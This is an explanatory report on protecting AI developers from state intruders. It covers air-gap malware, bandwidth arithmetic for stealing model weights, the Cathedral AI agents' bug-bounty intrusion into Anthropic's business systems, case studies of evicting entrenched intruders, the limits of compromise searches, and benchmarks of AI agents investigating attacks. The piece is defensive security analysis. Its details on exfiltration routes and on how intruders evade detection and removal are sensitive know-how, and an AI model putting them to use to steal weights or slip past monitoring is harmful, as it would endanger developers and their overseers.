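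Stuxnet also collected information about engineering projects on the machines it infected, according to SecurityWeek, but its makers didn't need to get anything out of the plant to break the centrifuges. Similarly, a saboteur who wants to corrupt an AI developer's training run doesn't need to get data out of the cluster.

Espionage across air gaps is also well documented. The security company ESET (2021) reviewed all 17 malware frameworks (sets of malicious programs that work together) then publicly known to attack air-gapped networks. Their operators all wanted to spy, and all of them used USB drives to move data across the gap. Most of the frameworks work roughly like this:

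1. The attackers infect a computer that has an internet connection, for example with a phishing email.
2. When someone plugs a USB drive into that computer, the malware copies itself to the drive.
3. The person takes the drive to an isolated computer, where the malware runs and saves documents to the drive.
4. When the drive returns to the first computer, the malware sends the documents to the attackers.

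The first computer corresponds to the foothold in the office network. A rarer version doesn't use this computer, and ESET thinks the attackers had someone on site to carry the drive.

About half of the 17 frameworks could only carry data outwards. Their operators couldn't send new commands, so the malware only followed its preprogrammed instructions, usually to survey the system and copy files. Most of the others accepted only a few simple commands. That is enough to steal office documents, but exploring an unfamiliar training cluster this way would be slow. All 17 attacked Windows, while AI clusters mostly run Linux. This is a small obstacle, because a state could write new tools for Linux.

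The true number of frameworks is probably higher than 17. Security companies find much malware through reports that their products send from customers' computers, and isolated computers don't send any. SecurityWeek reports that one sample of the USBStealer framework dates from 2005, nine years before anyone described the framework publicly. More cases have emerged since the review. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes a group, GoldenJackal, that stole data from European governments' isolated systems on at least three occasions, again with USB drives.

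These cases don't show how often such attacks fail, because nobody counts confiscated drives or malware that never reached the right machine. They do suggest that a developer could start by blocking ordinary USB drives and moving files only through its staging area, which would stop the method that all 17 frameworks relied on. Researchers keep finding stranger ways to leak data, such as through signals in a USB port's power supply (Ahmed, 2026, *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs*). As of 2021, ESET knew of no confirmed attack that had used this kind of channel outside a laboratory.

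### How long would it take to get a model out?

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it over a network link would take about 4.4 hours at one gigabit per second, a common speed for an office connection, and about 185 days at one megabit per second.

The table also includes some smaller files. The last column assumes that the thief uses only 5 per cent of the one-megabit link to avoid attracting attention.

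| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 5% of 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 185 days | 10 years |
| Weights compressed to half a byte per parameter | 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 2.5 years |
| Source code | 10 MB | Under a second | 80 seconds | 27 minutes |
| A written description of a method | 5 KB | Under a second | Under a second | Under a second |

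The bandwidth limit protects weights far better than algorithmic secrets, because any link fast enough to be useful could also carry out a few pages of text.

Even for weights, a limit of one megabit per second may be too high if nobody is monitoring the link. In a year, the link could carry almost two copies of the model. A patient intruder might accept a wait of months, particularly if they could compress the weights first and accept a slightly worse model. The limit mainly gives defenders months to notice a theft that might otherwise take an afternoon.

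A developer can't set the limit on outbound data as low as it likes, because the model's useful outputs have to leave through the same link. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each write 50 tokens a second, at four bytes per token. Together they produce 1,000 × 50 × 4 × 8 = 1.6 million bits a second. If nine tenths of that is intermediate reasoning that researchers don't need, the developer can discard it inside the enclave and set the limit at 160,000 bits a second. A thief using the whole link would then need just over three years to copy the full weights.

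With a million copies of the model, the link would have to be 1,000 times faster, and a thief could steal the model in only 28 hours. Thiergart and colleagues recommend discarding the model's reasoning in this way. They also accept that the bandwidth limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and call for other controls where it isn't. An AI developer with a very large automated research workforce might produce too much output for the limit to work just when its models were most worth stealing. It could keep more of the work inside the enclave, but the enclave would then need more software, and more staff would need access.

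The limited link leads only to the outer SL5 network, so the thief would still have to get the weights across the air gap. A portable drive can hold two terabytes, and the bandwidth limit doesn't stop someone from filling one inside the enclave. The draft allows encrypted media for large transfers between enclaves. The developer has to protect those drives with physical safeguards, the two-person rule and encryption, which makes a stolen drive useless without the key.

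Much of the research code would be outside the enclaves, in the outer network where researchers and AI models run experiments. The air gap and the rules for staff would protect it, but the enclaves' bandwidth limit wouldn't apply. An intruder who got malware onto a drive that regularly moved in and out of that network could steal methods without entering an enclave.

### Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic

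In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems while working under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outside researchers to find security flaws. The Washington Post saw a draft of the report. According to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), the agents needed less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat system. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that some of the messages were about advanced models.

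The agents got in through flaws in other companies' business software, which Anthropic used for administration and sales. Anthropic says Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed.

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic user account records. It said they hadn't reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off the access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

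Cathedral called the intrusion a warning to every American company that flaws in ordinary business software can endanger the most advanced organisations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

Cathedral and Anthropic both had reasons to present the events as they did. Cathedral sells AI security tools to the US government, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic was about to list its shares. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, although many companies struggle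 with this.

The intrusion is good evidence that an attacker could get a foothold in a leading developer's business systems in 2026. It also matters for the security of algorithmic secrets, because staff may discuss unpublished methods on Slack. One Anthropic employee had resigned publicly the month before, partly over the company's use of conventional business software for such dangerous technology.

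Anthropic's statement that the researchers didn't access the weights doesn't establish that they couldn't have. Cathedral might have stopped early because it was following good practice, or because it met a barrier it couldn't get past. The test was also short. A state that kept the same access for two years could have studied the administrators and waited for one to make a mistake, but Anthropic would also have had two years to detect the intrusion.

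Applying the clean source principle means looking at the IT systems that Cathedral reached. If any of them could install software on administrators' computers or reset their passwords, and those administrators could change the systems that guard the weights, a route to the weights existed even though Cathedral never used it. If Anthropic manages the weights with separate accounts and machines, the same foothold might not have provided a route. Neither company has published enough detail to tell which is true.

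## How hard is it to remove an entrenched intruder?

To remove an intruder who has spent months in a network, defenders need to find all the intruder's footholds and close them at about the same time. This can take weeks of preparation and several days without an internet connection, and one missed account can undo it. In May 2014 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, expelled one intruder but missed another, who later stole background-check files on 21.5 million people. Other evictions seem to have worked, though it is hard to be sure.

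### The order of an eviction

Professional responders usually work in this order:

1. They leave the foothold they have found alone and quietly watch how the intruder uses it.
2. They trace every machine, account and key that the intruder may have reached.
3. They prepare clean machines and new accounts, and decide who will do what.
4. They cut off all of the intruder's known access at once.
5. They replace keys and passwords, and rebuild machines the intruder may have altered, before reconnecting the network.
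6. They watch for the intruder's return.

If defenders changed the passwords while the intruder still controlled the login server, the intruder could copy the new ones. Removing a hidden program as soon as they found it would alert the intruder, who could then switch to another.

In May 2021 CISA published instructions for federal agencies where the SVR had used its SolarWinds backdoor to move deeper into the network. CISA told them to disconnect from the internet for three to five days and complete every step in order. While offline, they had to remove known malware, reload the software on network devices, rebuild altered machines, and change every password and device key. They also had to reset the secret behind the network's internal login tickets twice, because the system still accepts the previous secret after a single reset. After reconnecting, they had 60 days to tighten control of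 administrators' accounts.

CISA required agencies tracing the damage to treat any password or key found on a compromised machine as at risk, and any system later accessed from the same account as compromised. If one administrator's laptop was compromised, an agency could therefore have to treat hundreds of servers as compromised too.

CISA also warned that if the intruders had gained administrator access or forged login tokens, fixing individual accounts and servers "will likely not lead to the adversary's removal from the network". The affected agency then had to rebuild its whole login system, and in many cases CISA thought it safest to rebuild everything. CISA let agencies disconnect only the compromised machines and accounts if they could identify all of them. But it pointed out that an intruder with stolen passwords often looks like an ordinary user, so few agencies could have been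 confident that they had found them all.

Four years later, many organisations still struggled to identify the right eviction steps and put them in the right order, CISA's Jermaine Roebuck said, as MeriTalk reported. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announced two free tools. One is a database of more than 100 countermeasures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Unveils Eviction Strategies Tool to Aid Incident Response*. The other is a web application that matches these countermeasures to what investigators have found and produces a plan within minutes. The tools should reduce planning mistakes, but the plan can't cover a foothold that investigators have missed.

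### Acting early or waiting

Defenders who act on the day they discover an intrusion remove the foothold they know about, but they also alert the intruder, who may have others. If they wait, they can learn more, but the theft continues.

As an invented example, suppose an intruder has five footholds and adds no more while defenders quietly watch. Every two weeks, the defenders have a 50 per cent chance of finding each foothold they haven't yet found. After two weeks, the chance that they have found all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. It rises to 24 per cent after four weeks, 72 per cent after eight and 92 per cent after twelve. If there is also a one-in-five chance of a sixth foothold on a device that keeps no records, their chance of finding every foothold can't rise above 80 per cent, however long they wait.

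How long to wait before removing an intruder also depends on what they could steal. Another month may be acceptable if the intruder is reading old sales documents, but not if they could copy a new model in an afternoon. Defenders can sometimes disconnect the most valuable data first and keep watching the rest of the network. Disconnecting the data may alert the intruder, although a company can disguise it as routine maintenance.

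### Two intruders at the Office of Personnel Management

OPM waited about two months before trying to remove its intruder. On 20 March 2014 US-CERT, a federal cybersecurity team, told OPM that data was leaving its network. With help from the FBI and the NSA, OPM watched the intruder, whom congressional investigators later called Hacker X1. Then X1 installed keystroke-recording software on several database administrators' computers, and OPM worried that X1 would go after the background-check files next.

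OPM's head of security operations, Jeff Wagner, told investigators that "the risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone." OPM carried out its "Big Bang" plan over a three-day weekend. According to CBS News' *Report slams government agency for missed opportunities before hack*, staff reset administrators' accounts, created new accounts for affected users and took compromised systems offline. OPM was confident that the intruder, X1, had gone.

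But another intruder, Hacker X2, had entered 20 days earlier with a login belonging to KeyPoint, a contractor that did background checks. X2 had already installed malware and a backdoor, which the Big Bang didn't remove. The dates below come from Krebs on Security (2016), which summarises the House report, and from an official timeline published in FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015).

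| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 March 2014 | US-CERT warns OPM about X1 |
| 7 May 2014 | X2 logs in with the contractor's account |
| 27 May 2014 | OPM carries out the Big Bang against X1 |
| 3 July to August 2014 | X2 steals the background-check files |
| 15 December 2014 | X2 steals 4.2 million personnel records |
| 26 March 2015 | X2 begins stealing fingerprints, eventually those of 5.6 million people |
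| 15 April 2015 | OPM finds the first sign of X2 |

X2 spent 343 days in the network before OPM noticed, and the theft of the background-check files began 37 days after the Big Bang.

Evicting the intruders sooner, in April, wouldn't necessarily have helped, because X2 could still have used the contractor's login in May. The House investigators emphasized OPM's basic security more than the delay. They concluded that two-factor authentication for remote logins, which OPM adopted only in early 2015, would have prevented X2's continued access. It would have worked best if OPM had adopted it before 7 May 2014, because after that X2 also had a backdoor.

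Waiting may still have done harm. The intruders took manuals that described OPM's systems, and the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) found that the 2014 and 2015 breaches were "likely connected and possibly coordinated". If so, OPM may have been watching one part of an operation while another part got in.

OPM disagreed with much of the report. The committee's top Democrat, Elijah Cummings, refused to support it, partly because it didn't properly address contractors' role in security. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) quotes the investigators' finding that OPM had kept too few records for anyone to establish everything the hackers took.

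### Intruders who resist

Some intruders actively resist removal. In 2014, NSA staff tried to expel state hackers from an unclassified US government network. Each time the staff cut the channel the hackers used to control their malware, the hackers set up another. This went on for about 24 hours, and the NSA's deputy director, Richard Ledgett, called it "basically hand-to-hand combat within a network". Defense One's *Once Stealthy, Russian Hackers Now Go Toe to Toe with US Defenders* (2017) reports that the NSA eventually got them out.

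Ledgett named neither the country nor the agency and at first gave the wrong year. Nextgov's *NSA Engaged in Massive Battle with Russian Hackers in 2014* (2017) relays the Washington Post's account that the hackers were Russian and the network belonged to the State Department, which had to shut down its email for several days. According to the Post, an allied spy agency had taken control of security cameras in the hackers' workplace and was monitoring their operations. A private company evicting the same hackers probably would not have such help.

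Barracuda faced similar resistance across many customers at once when it tried to remove hackers from its Email Security Gateway, a device that filters a company's email. The hackers, whom Mandiant linked to the Chinese government, had been breaking into the devices since October 2022. Barracuda patched the flaw on 20 May 2023 and sent out another fix the next day. Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability*, describe how the hackers quickly altered their malware to survive the fixes. Between 22 and 24 May, the hackers targeted victims in at least 16 countries.

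On 6 June Barracuda told customers to replace every compromised device immediately, even if they had patched it, and supplied the replacements free. About 5 per cent of active devices showed signs of compromise. Reinstalling the software would have been cheaper, but Barracuda couldn't see into all the compromised devices and was dealing with skilled intruders, as Austin Larsen of Mandiant explained in TechTarget's *Chinese nation-state actor behind Barracuda ESG attacks*.

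The hackers had also prepared for customers to replace their devices. Customers often copy the settings from an old device to a new one, so the hackers installed malware that could be copied along with them. They reserved it for their most valuable targets, about 2.5 per cent of the compromised devices. The Record's *Chinese hackers accused of using Barracuda bug against federal, local US agencies* reports that Mandiant and Barracuda saw this happen and notified the victims.

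Replacing the device with a clean one didn't always remove the hackers, because they had sometimes used the old one to move further into the network. CISA (2023) told customers who had managed the device with a powerful company account to investigate every login used on it.

### Evictions that seem to have held

OPM's next eviction seems to have gone better. In April 2015 it installed new software to block malware across its networks. According to the official timeline, it had expelled the hackers by 24 April and confirmed on 30 April that their malware was gone. A former Homeland Security official told FCW that this seemed rather quick, and that you can be surer of having removed malware than of having removed the hackers. OPM later required two-factor authentication for all users and allowed remote access only from government-owned computers, according to the House Oversight Committee.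 It had already begun work on a replacement network. The House report came out 17 months after the hackers' removal, and Krebs on Security's account of it mentions no further theft.

The Barracuda campaign had largely ended by June 2023, and Mandiant hadn't seen the hackers use the flaw to break into any more devices since the patch. But the FBI warned later that summer, as SecurityWeek reported, that even patched devices remained at risk, and it also advised replacing them. Nobody has published how many customers were free of the hackers after replacing their devices.

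An intruder's behaviour can also suggest that an eviction worked. As soon as Microsoft revoked the key Storm-0558 had stolen, the group turned to phishing, which it had little reason to do if it could still read the mailboxes. Midnight Blizzard's attempts to get back into Microsoft are weaker evidence, because the group was also using secrets from stolen email. An intruder may try to break in again while keeping a foothold in reserve.

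In the more successful cases, defenders removed the intruders' means of returning as well as their malware. OPM tightened remote logins, Barracuda replaced whole devices and Microsoft revoked the stolen key. The defenders also had experienced outside help, from government agencies or specialist companies, and kept looking for the intruders afterwards. These measures don't guarantee success, since Hewlett Packard also had outside experts and removed all known footholds at once, but the Cloud Hopper hackers returned.

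Confidence that an intruder is gone should grow slowly. CISA told agencies to give their leaders an estimate of the remaining risk and to stay alert after reconnecting because the SVR had shown "extreme patience". A quiet first month is weak evidence of removal for intruders like the BRICKSTORM hackers, who used a time-delayed backdoor. Telecom companies have faced the same uncertainty since Salt Typhoon. If OPM had judged the Big Bang by whether X1 returned, it would have counted the operation as a success while X2 was copying the files.

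### Evicting an intruder from an AI developer

An AI developer would first have to decide whether to stop its training cluster. Under CISA's definition, machines that share logins with a compromised system belong to the same network, so a cluster that accepts the office's accounts needs the full eviction. A cluster with its own login system and no connection to the office might be able to keep training while engineers clean the office network, provided they have no other reason to suspect the cluster is compromised.

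Stopping the cluster would be expensive but probably bearable. If it has 100,000 chips, each worth $2 an hour, three to five idle days would cost about $14 million to $24 million. Engineers regularly save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and can restart from one, so the developer wouldn't lose the whole run. Disconnecting the systems that serve customers would also interrupt sales and break other companies' products that depend on the model.

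Replacing every key would disrupt more of the company's work. In the earlier example of a developer with 400 staff and 1,200 AI agents, the agents alone had 4,800 permissions. If each took five minutes to replace by hand, the work would take 400 hours, or a 40-hour week for ten people. Software could do it much faster, but the developer would have to be sure the intruder didn't control that software. Agents would stop in the middle of tasks, data from suppliers would stop arriving, and old scripts with passwords written into them would fail. Security staff would then have to work out which failed logins came from forgotten scripts and which from the intruder trying an old password.

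The slowest part might be rebuilding the systems that turn source code into finished programs. Engineers can't safely release new software, including security fixes, until those systems work again. They also need clean copies of their tools from outside the old network and have to check the source code for changes the intruder made. As Barracuda's customers found, copying old settings onto new machines can bring the intruder back. AI developers often set up thousands of servers from the same few files, so one altered file could affect the whole cluster.

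The company would have to plan all this without the intruder noticing. Cathedral's agents reached Slack messages at Anthropic, and an intruder with the same access could read about an eviction planned on Slack. The people involved would need separate laptops and accounts, and the company couldn't tell most of its staff until the network went down.

A rebuilt cluster can still hold a model that the intruder has tampered with. If the intruder reached the training data on day 30 of a 90-day run, the developer may have to return to a checkpoint from before day 30 and repeat 60 days of training. The developer can't tell which checkpoints are safe if its records don't show when the intruder first reached the data.

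## Can an organisation establish that no state intruder is present?

No organisation can prove that its network is free of intruders, because a search shows only that the searchers found nothing in the places and records they checked. An organisation can still gather enough evidence to be fairly confident. The best-known dispute over such evidence concerns Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state campaign against American phone companies. Several of the companies said they had removed or contained the hackers, but in February 2026 two of them were still refusing to show a senator the security assessments that might support this.

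### The limits of proof

Engineers can prove some facts about a small, fixed program, such as that it never writes to memory it shouldn't touch. But a company's network consists of thousands of programs, devices and people that change every day, and nobody has a complete description of it to reason from.

It can be hard to establish that even a single program is harmless. In 1984 the computer scientist Fred Cohen showed that no virus detector can be right about every possible program. For any detector, an attacker can write a program that runs the detector on its own code, spreads if the answer is "harmless" and does nothing if the answer is "virus", so the detector is wrong either way.

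This matters less in practice than it may seem. A company has to judge only the programs it runs, and it can refuse to run any it hasn't approved. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may not need a virus.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a more practical problem the same year in the lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Thompson had altered a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. When the altered compiler translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password. When it translated a new version of the compiler, it inserted the code for both alterations. Thompson could then delete every trace from the source code, so that an engineer who read all of it would find nothing, and the attack would still continue from one compiler to the next.

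David A. Wheeler, a software security researcher, later developed a test for this attack, called diverse double-compiling. It starts from a suspect compiler that was supposedly made by translating its own source code:

1. An engineer translates that source code with a second, unrelated compiler. The result should behave like the suspect compiler, although its instructions will differ.
2. The engineer uses this new compiler to translate the same source code again.
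3. The engineer compares the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the two match, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code. The test assumes that the second compiler doesn't contain the same hidden attack and that compiling the same code always gives the same result. A match doesn't show that the source code is harmless.

Reproducible builds apply a similar comparison to ordinary software. They assume that an attacker hasn't compromised both parties who build the program, or a compiler they both use.

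Hardware attestation checks what software a machine has loaded. As the machine starts, it records a digital fingerprint of each piece of software, and a security chip signs these fingerprints with a key that should never leave the chip. Another computer then compares them with an approved list. The check assumes that the chip is sound, that nobody has extracted the key and that the approved software was clean. It also tends to miss an intruder who exploits a flaw in an approved program after the machine has started.

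These methods can make a developer quite sure about a limited set of machines running known software, but they can't establish whether the person using an engineer's account is the engineer.

### What a compromise assessment can miss

In a compromise assessment, investigators collect records of logins, network traffic, and changes to accounts and permissions, along with lists of programs that start automatically. They compare these with the known methods of hacking groups and look for anything unusual for that company.

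CISA (2025) described one such search, which it carried out with the US Coast Guard at an infrastructure organisation that had invited them in. They found no sign of an intruder. But the organisation didn't send its workstations' logs to its central monitoring system, didn't record the full commands people ran, and hadn't kept logs long enough for a thorough search of past activity. It also hadn't established what normal activity looked like. The investigators therefore couldn't search properly for living off the land or the misuse of valid accounts, the methods Volt Typhoon relied on.

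They did find out how easily an intruder could have moved around the network. Scripts on many workstations contained administrator passwords in plain text. With the organisation's permission, CISA used one of these passwords to log in to a workstation and connect from there to another. Ordinary office accounts could also reach the network that held the control equipment. These findings gave the organisation strong reasons to fix its network, but the search was only weak evidence that no intruder was present.

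| Blind spot | Why a search can miss the intruder | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Expired logs | The intruder entered before the oldest record | Keeping logs for years, in a store that ordinary administrators can't alter |
| Network appliances | Many can't run ordinary security software | A complete list of devices, and comparison of their software with the maker's copy |
| Firmware | It runs beneath the operating system, which most search tools rely on for their answers | Attestation, or replacing the device |
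| Valid accounts | Each login looks normal on its own | Records of normal behaviour, and asking staff whether they made a particular login |

Missing logs hampered both the BRICKSTORM and the Storm-0558 investigations.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers and ignores false alarms, 100 similar companies each have a 50 per cent chance of having an intruder, and a search finds 60 per cent of the intruders present. On average, 50 companies have an intruder, and the search finds 30 of these intruders and misses 20. Seventy companies therefore receive a clean result: the 50 without an intruder and the 20 where the search missed one. A company with a clean result still has a 20/70, or about 29 per cent, chance of having an intruder.

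In general, if *p* is the chance of intrusion before the search and *d* is the share of intruders that the search finds, the chance after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*].

Suppose the companies with clean results pay for a second, independent search, which finds 12 of the 20 remaining intruders and misses eight. A company with two clean results then has an 8 in 58 chance, or about 14 per cent, of having an intruder. But if the second team reads the same logs with the same tools, it may miss the same 20 intruders, which would leave the chance at 29 per cent.

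Real searches probably fall in between. Suppose 15 of the 50 intruders are hiding in firmware or on devices that keep no records, where neither team can look. If each search finds six in seven of the other 35, the first search still finds 30, but a second can find at most five more.

| Clean searches | Fully independent searches | 15 of the 50 intruders out of reach | Identical blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
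| One | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Two | 14% | 24% | 29% |
| Three | 6% | 23% | 29% |

No number of repeat searches can bring the chance in the middle column below 15/65, or about 23 per cent. The company would gain more from one search of the devices that the earlier teams couldn't examine.

The chance of intrusion that remains after a clean search also depends on the starting estimate. A clean result from the first search reduces a 10 per cent chance to about 4 per cent, but a 90 per cent chance only to 78 per cent. People who know the AI industry disagree about how likely it is that states are already inside the leading developers' networks, so they could reasonably draw very different conclusions from the same clean result.

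### Salt Typhoon

The Salt Typhoon hackers broke into at least nine American phone and internet companies. They collected records of who was calling whom, listened to some people's calls, and at some companies reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. American officials began investigating in late spring 2024. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* reports that senior officials confirmed about six months later that the hackers still had access. The officials didn't yet know the full extent of the intrusions and couldn't say when the companies would remove the hackers.

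AT&T, Verizon, Lumen and others said they had removed or contained the hackers. Experts interviewed for CyberScoop's *A house full of open windows* objected that the companies' statements were full of legalese, described a single moment, and didn't account for the many ways the hackers could return. A serious search of one phone company might mean examining tens of thousands of machines, many inherited from companies it had bought. Silas Cutler of the security company Censys also said that too few specific technical traces of the group were available for a reliable search. Censys found that the number of devices visible on the public internet, of the kinds the hackers reportedly targeted, fell by only 25 per cent in the six months after October 2024.

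The FBI's Brett Leatherman was more positive but still cautious. In an interview for Nextgov/FCW's *FBI awaits signal that Salt Typhoon is fully excised from telecom firms* (2025), he said the hackers were "largely contained", but the FBI was waiting for the companies to say whether the hackers had gone completely. Companies that thought they had contained the hackers were watching for them to resurface and still checking whether they had set up other ways in. Later, in CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official*, he described the hackers as "dormant" and "locked into the location they're in".

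If that description was right, some of the hackers were still there. "Contained" is a weaker claim than "removed", and it is hard to check because a dormant intruder produces few new traces. The FBI was also relying on the companies to judge their own success, although the companies had an obvious interest in saying that the problem was over.

By the end of 2025 the US government still hadn't reached a single view on whether the Salt Typhoon hackers were gone. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told reporters that December, "I believe they're still inside." Warner had received conflicting assessments from the intelligence agencies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack 'still inside' government* (2025). Some reported no recent evidence that the hackers were taking data, but one would expect the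 same if they were dormant.

Senator Maria Cantwell tried to get the evidence from AT&T and Verizon. Both confirmed that Mandiant had assessed their security after the Salt Typhoon hack, but neither would hand over the results. Cantwell then asked Mandiant, which also did not provide them, apparently because the two companies had intervened. On 3 February 2026, she asked the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee to call both chief executives to a hearing, according to the committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*.

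A company might withhold such a report because it lists weaknesses the company hasn't fixed, or because it could be used in a lawsuit, so the refusal isn't evidence that the hackers were still there. But a report that outsiders can't read gives them little reason to believe the company's claim. At a Senate hearing in December, Debra Jordan, a former official of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), had proposed a "verification regime" that would hold the phone companies to a structured plan and produce the information Cantwell had asked for, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*. Two weeks before the hearing, the FCC had withdrawn rules that would have required annual verification of the companies' security plans, saying the rules were legally flawed and ineffective.

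### Later disclosures

Disclosures since then haven't settled whether the hackers have gone. In August 2026 a bipartisan House committee reported that three Chinese state-owned phone companies still had equipment and network links in the United States. Regulators had denied or revoked the companies' licences between 2019 and 2022 but had never ordered them to remove the equipment. One company's network appeared at least 192 times in the routes to Salt Typhoon's servers around the time the campaign became public (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*). The committee called this evidence suggestive but not definitive, and didn't allege that the company's American staff had known about the hacking.

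T-Mobile's account of its own intrusion is more persuasive because it is narrower. In 2024 its staff noticed suspicious traffic that seemed to come from a router in a Californian data centre, but they found that router switched off. PhoneArena (2026) reports that they traced the traffic to another company's router in Chicago, which somebody had disguised as the Californian one. T-Mobile's security chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues then went to a data centre near Seattle and cut the cable of the T-Mobile device that the Chicago router had been communicating with. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that they had been searching for months.

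Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Caught Hackers Early, Averting Data Leak* (2024) reports, citing people familiar with the breach, that T-Mobile knew where the intruders had entered and was "highly confident" that their method of access was gone. This could be true even if the hackers had another way in. In its own report, published in November 2026, T-Mobile says it stopped the hackers before they reached customers' calls and messages. But TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026) points out that the report doesn't give enough technical detail for outsiders to confirm this.

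### Decoys and red teams

Decoys can catch intruders whom a search of the logs would miss. An AI developer might create a false document about an unpublished training method, or an administrator account that no employee uses. An intruder with a valid account looks like any other employee until they open the document or try the decoy account. But an intruder who can read the security team's messages may learn which files are false. If nobody uses the decoys for a year, the developer has some evidence that no active, curious intruder is present, but very little evidence that no dormant one is.

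A company can measure how well its searchers find intruders by hiring an outside red team to act like real attackers. Suppose the red team secretly plants ten footholds and the searchers find six. Their measured success rate is 60 per cent, the figure in the worked example, but with only ten trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. If the chance of an intrusion was 50 per cent before a search, finding nothing would lower it to between 11 and 43 per cent. If the searchers had found 60 out of 100 planted footholds instead, that range would narrow to about 23 to 33 per cent.

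Even this more precise estimate applies only to footholds like those the red team planted. A state service may hide its footholds better and may have had years to do so. The red team also has to keep the test secret from the searchers, who would otherwise look harder than usual.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Of the proposed measures, the experts ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness and protocols for auditing AI companies' security seventh for importance. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells both services. RAND arranged independent reviews to check for bias.

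### Intelligence from governments

A spy agency may learn of an intrusion by watching the attackers' servers or reading their messages. A specific warning can be more useful than a long search. OPM discovered its first intruder because another part of the government told it that data was leaving its network. Gekker and colleagues list sharing classified intelligence with AI developers among their priorities, since no single company can match a hostile state's resources.

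Silence from a government is weak evidence that no state intruder is present. The NSA didn't see Salt Typhoon until Microsoft alerted it, and agencies with access to secret intelligence gave Warner conflicting answers. An agency may also know about an intrusion and say nothing, because a warning could reveal how it found out. If it does send a warning, the developer may find it hard to act on if its security staff lack the clearances to read it.

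Governments sometimes hold back less sensitive information too, which leaves companies unable to act on it. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that for four years CISA withheld from the public a 2022 study it had commissioned, which warned that American phone networks "can be readily compromised from anywhere in the world". Senator Ron Wyden argues that publication in 2022 would have given Congress time to prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks by setting security standards. This is uncertain, because two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers hadn't used a weak phone-network protocol identified in the study to get in, although one said they had used it for early reconnaissance.

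### Searches by AI

AI agents can read far more records than a human team, which should help most in finding intruders who leave only faint traces. The published tests show that agents can already do much of an investigation once someone gives them a starting point.

*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 56 attacks from public reports and hid them among 16.4 million log records, of which fewer than 0.07 per cent belonged to an attack. It tested AI agents using eleven models on ten of the attacks, giving each agent one lead from the attack and two from ordinary activity. On average, the agents retrieved enough evidence to establish 44.3 per cent of the attackers' actions that the logs could establish. Their reports cited enough evidence for only 25 per cent, so the agents often left out relevant records they had retrieved.

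The best result came from GPT-6 Astra, which retrieved enough evidence for 80.3 per cent of these actions when it had complete logs. Looking up only the three leads would have yielded enough for 16.4 per cent.

In the same experiment, complete logs held enough evidence to establish 97.3 per cent of the attackers' actions. This fell to 65.3 per cent when Wang and colleagues set realistic limits on how long the company kept its logs, and to 37.3 per cent with network records alone. If GPT-6 Astra kept its 80.3 per cent success rate with the time-limited logs, it could establish only about 52 per cent of the attackers' actions (0.653 × 0.803). A better model could raise that to at most 65.3 per cent, because it couldn't recover deleted records.

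Agents also raise false suspicions. The security company Legion built simulated companies whose staff sometimes work late, log in from abroad or copy many files, as an attacker might. Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026), in *LEGION*, gave agents an alert from one of 74 types of attack and asked them to find the rest of the attack. The agents found 82 to 88 per cent of the technical traces they were meant to find, such as network addresses, but only 61 to 72 per cent of the traces they reported came from the attack. At an AI developer, following up the unrelated traces could mean repeatedly suspending innocent researchers' accounts.

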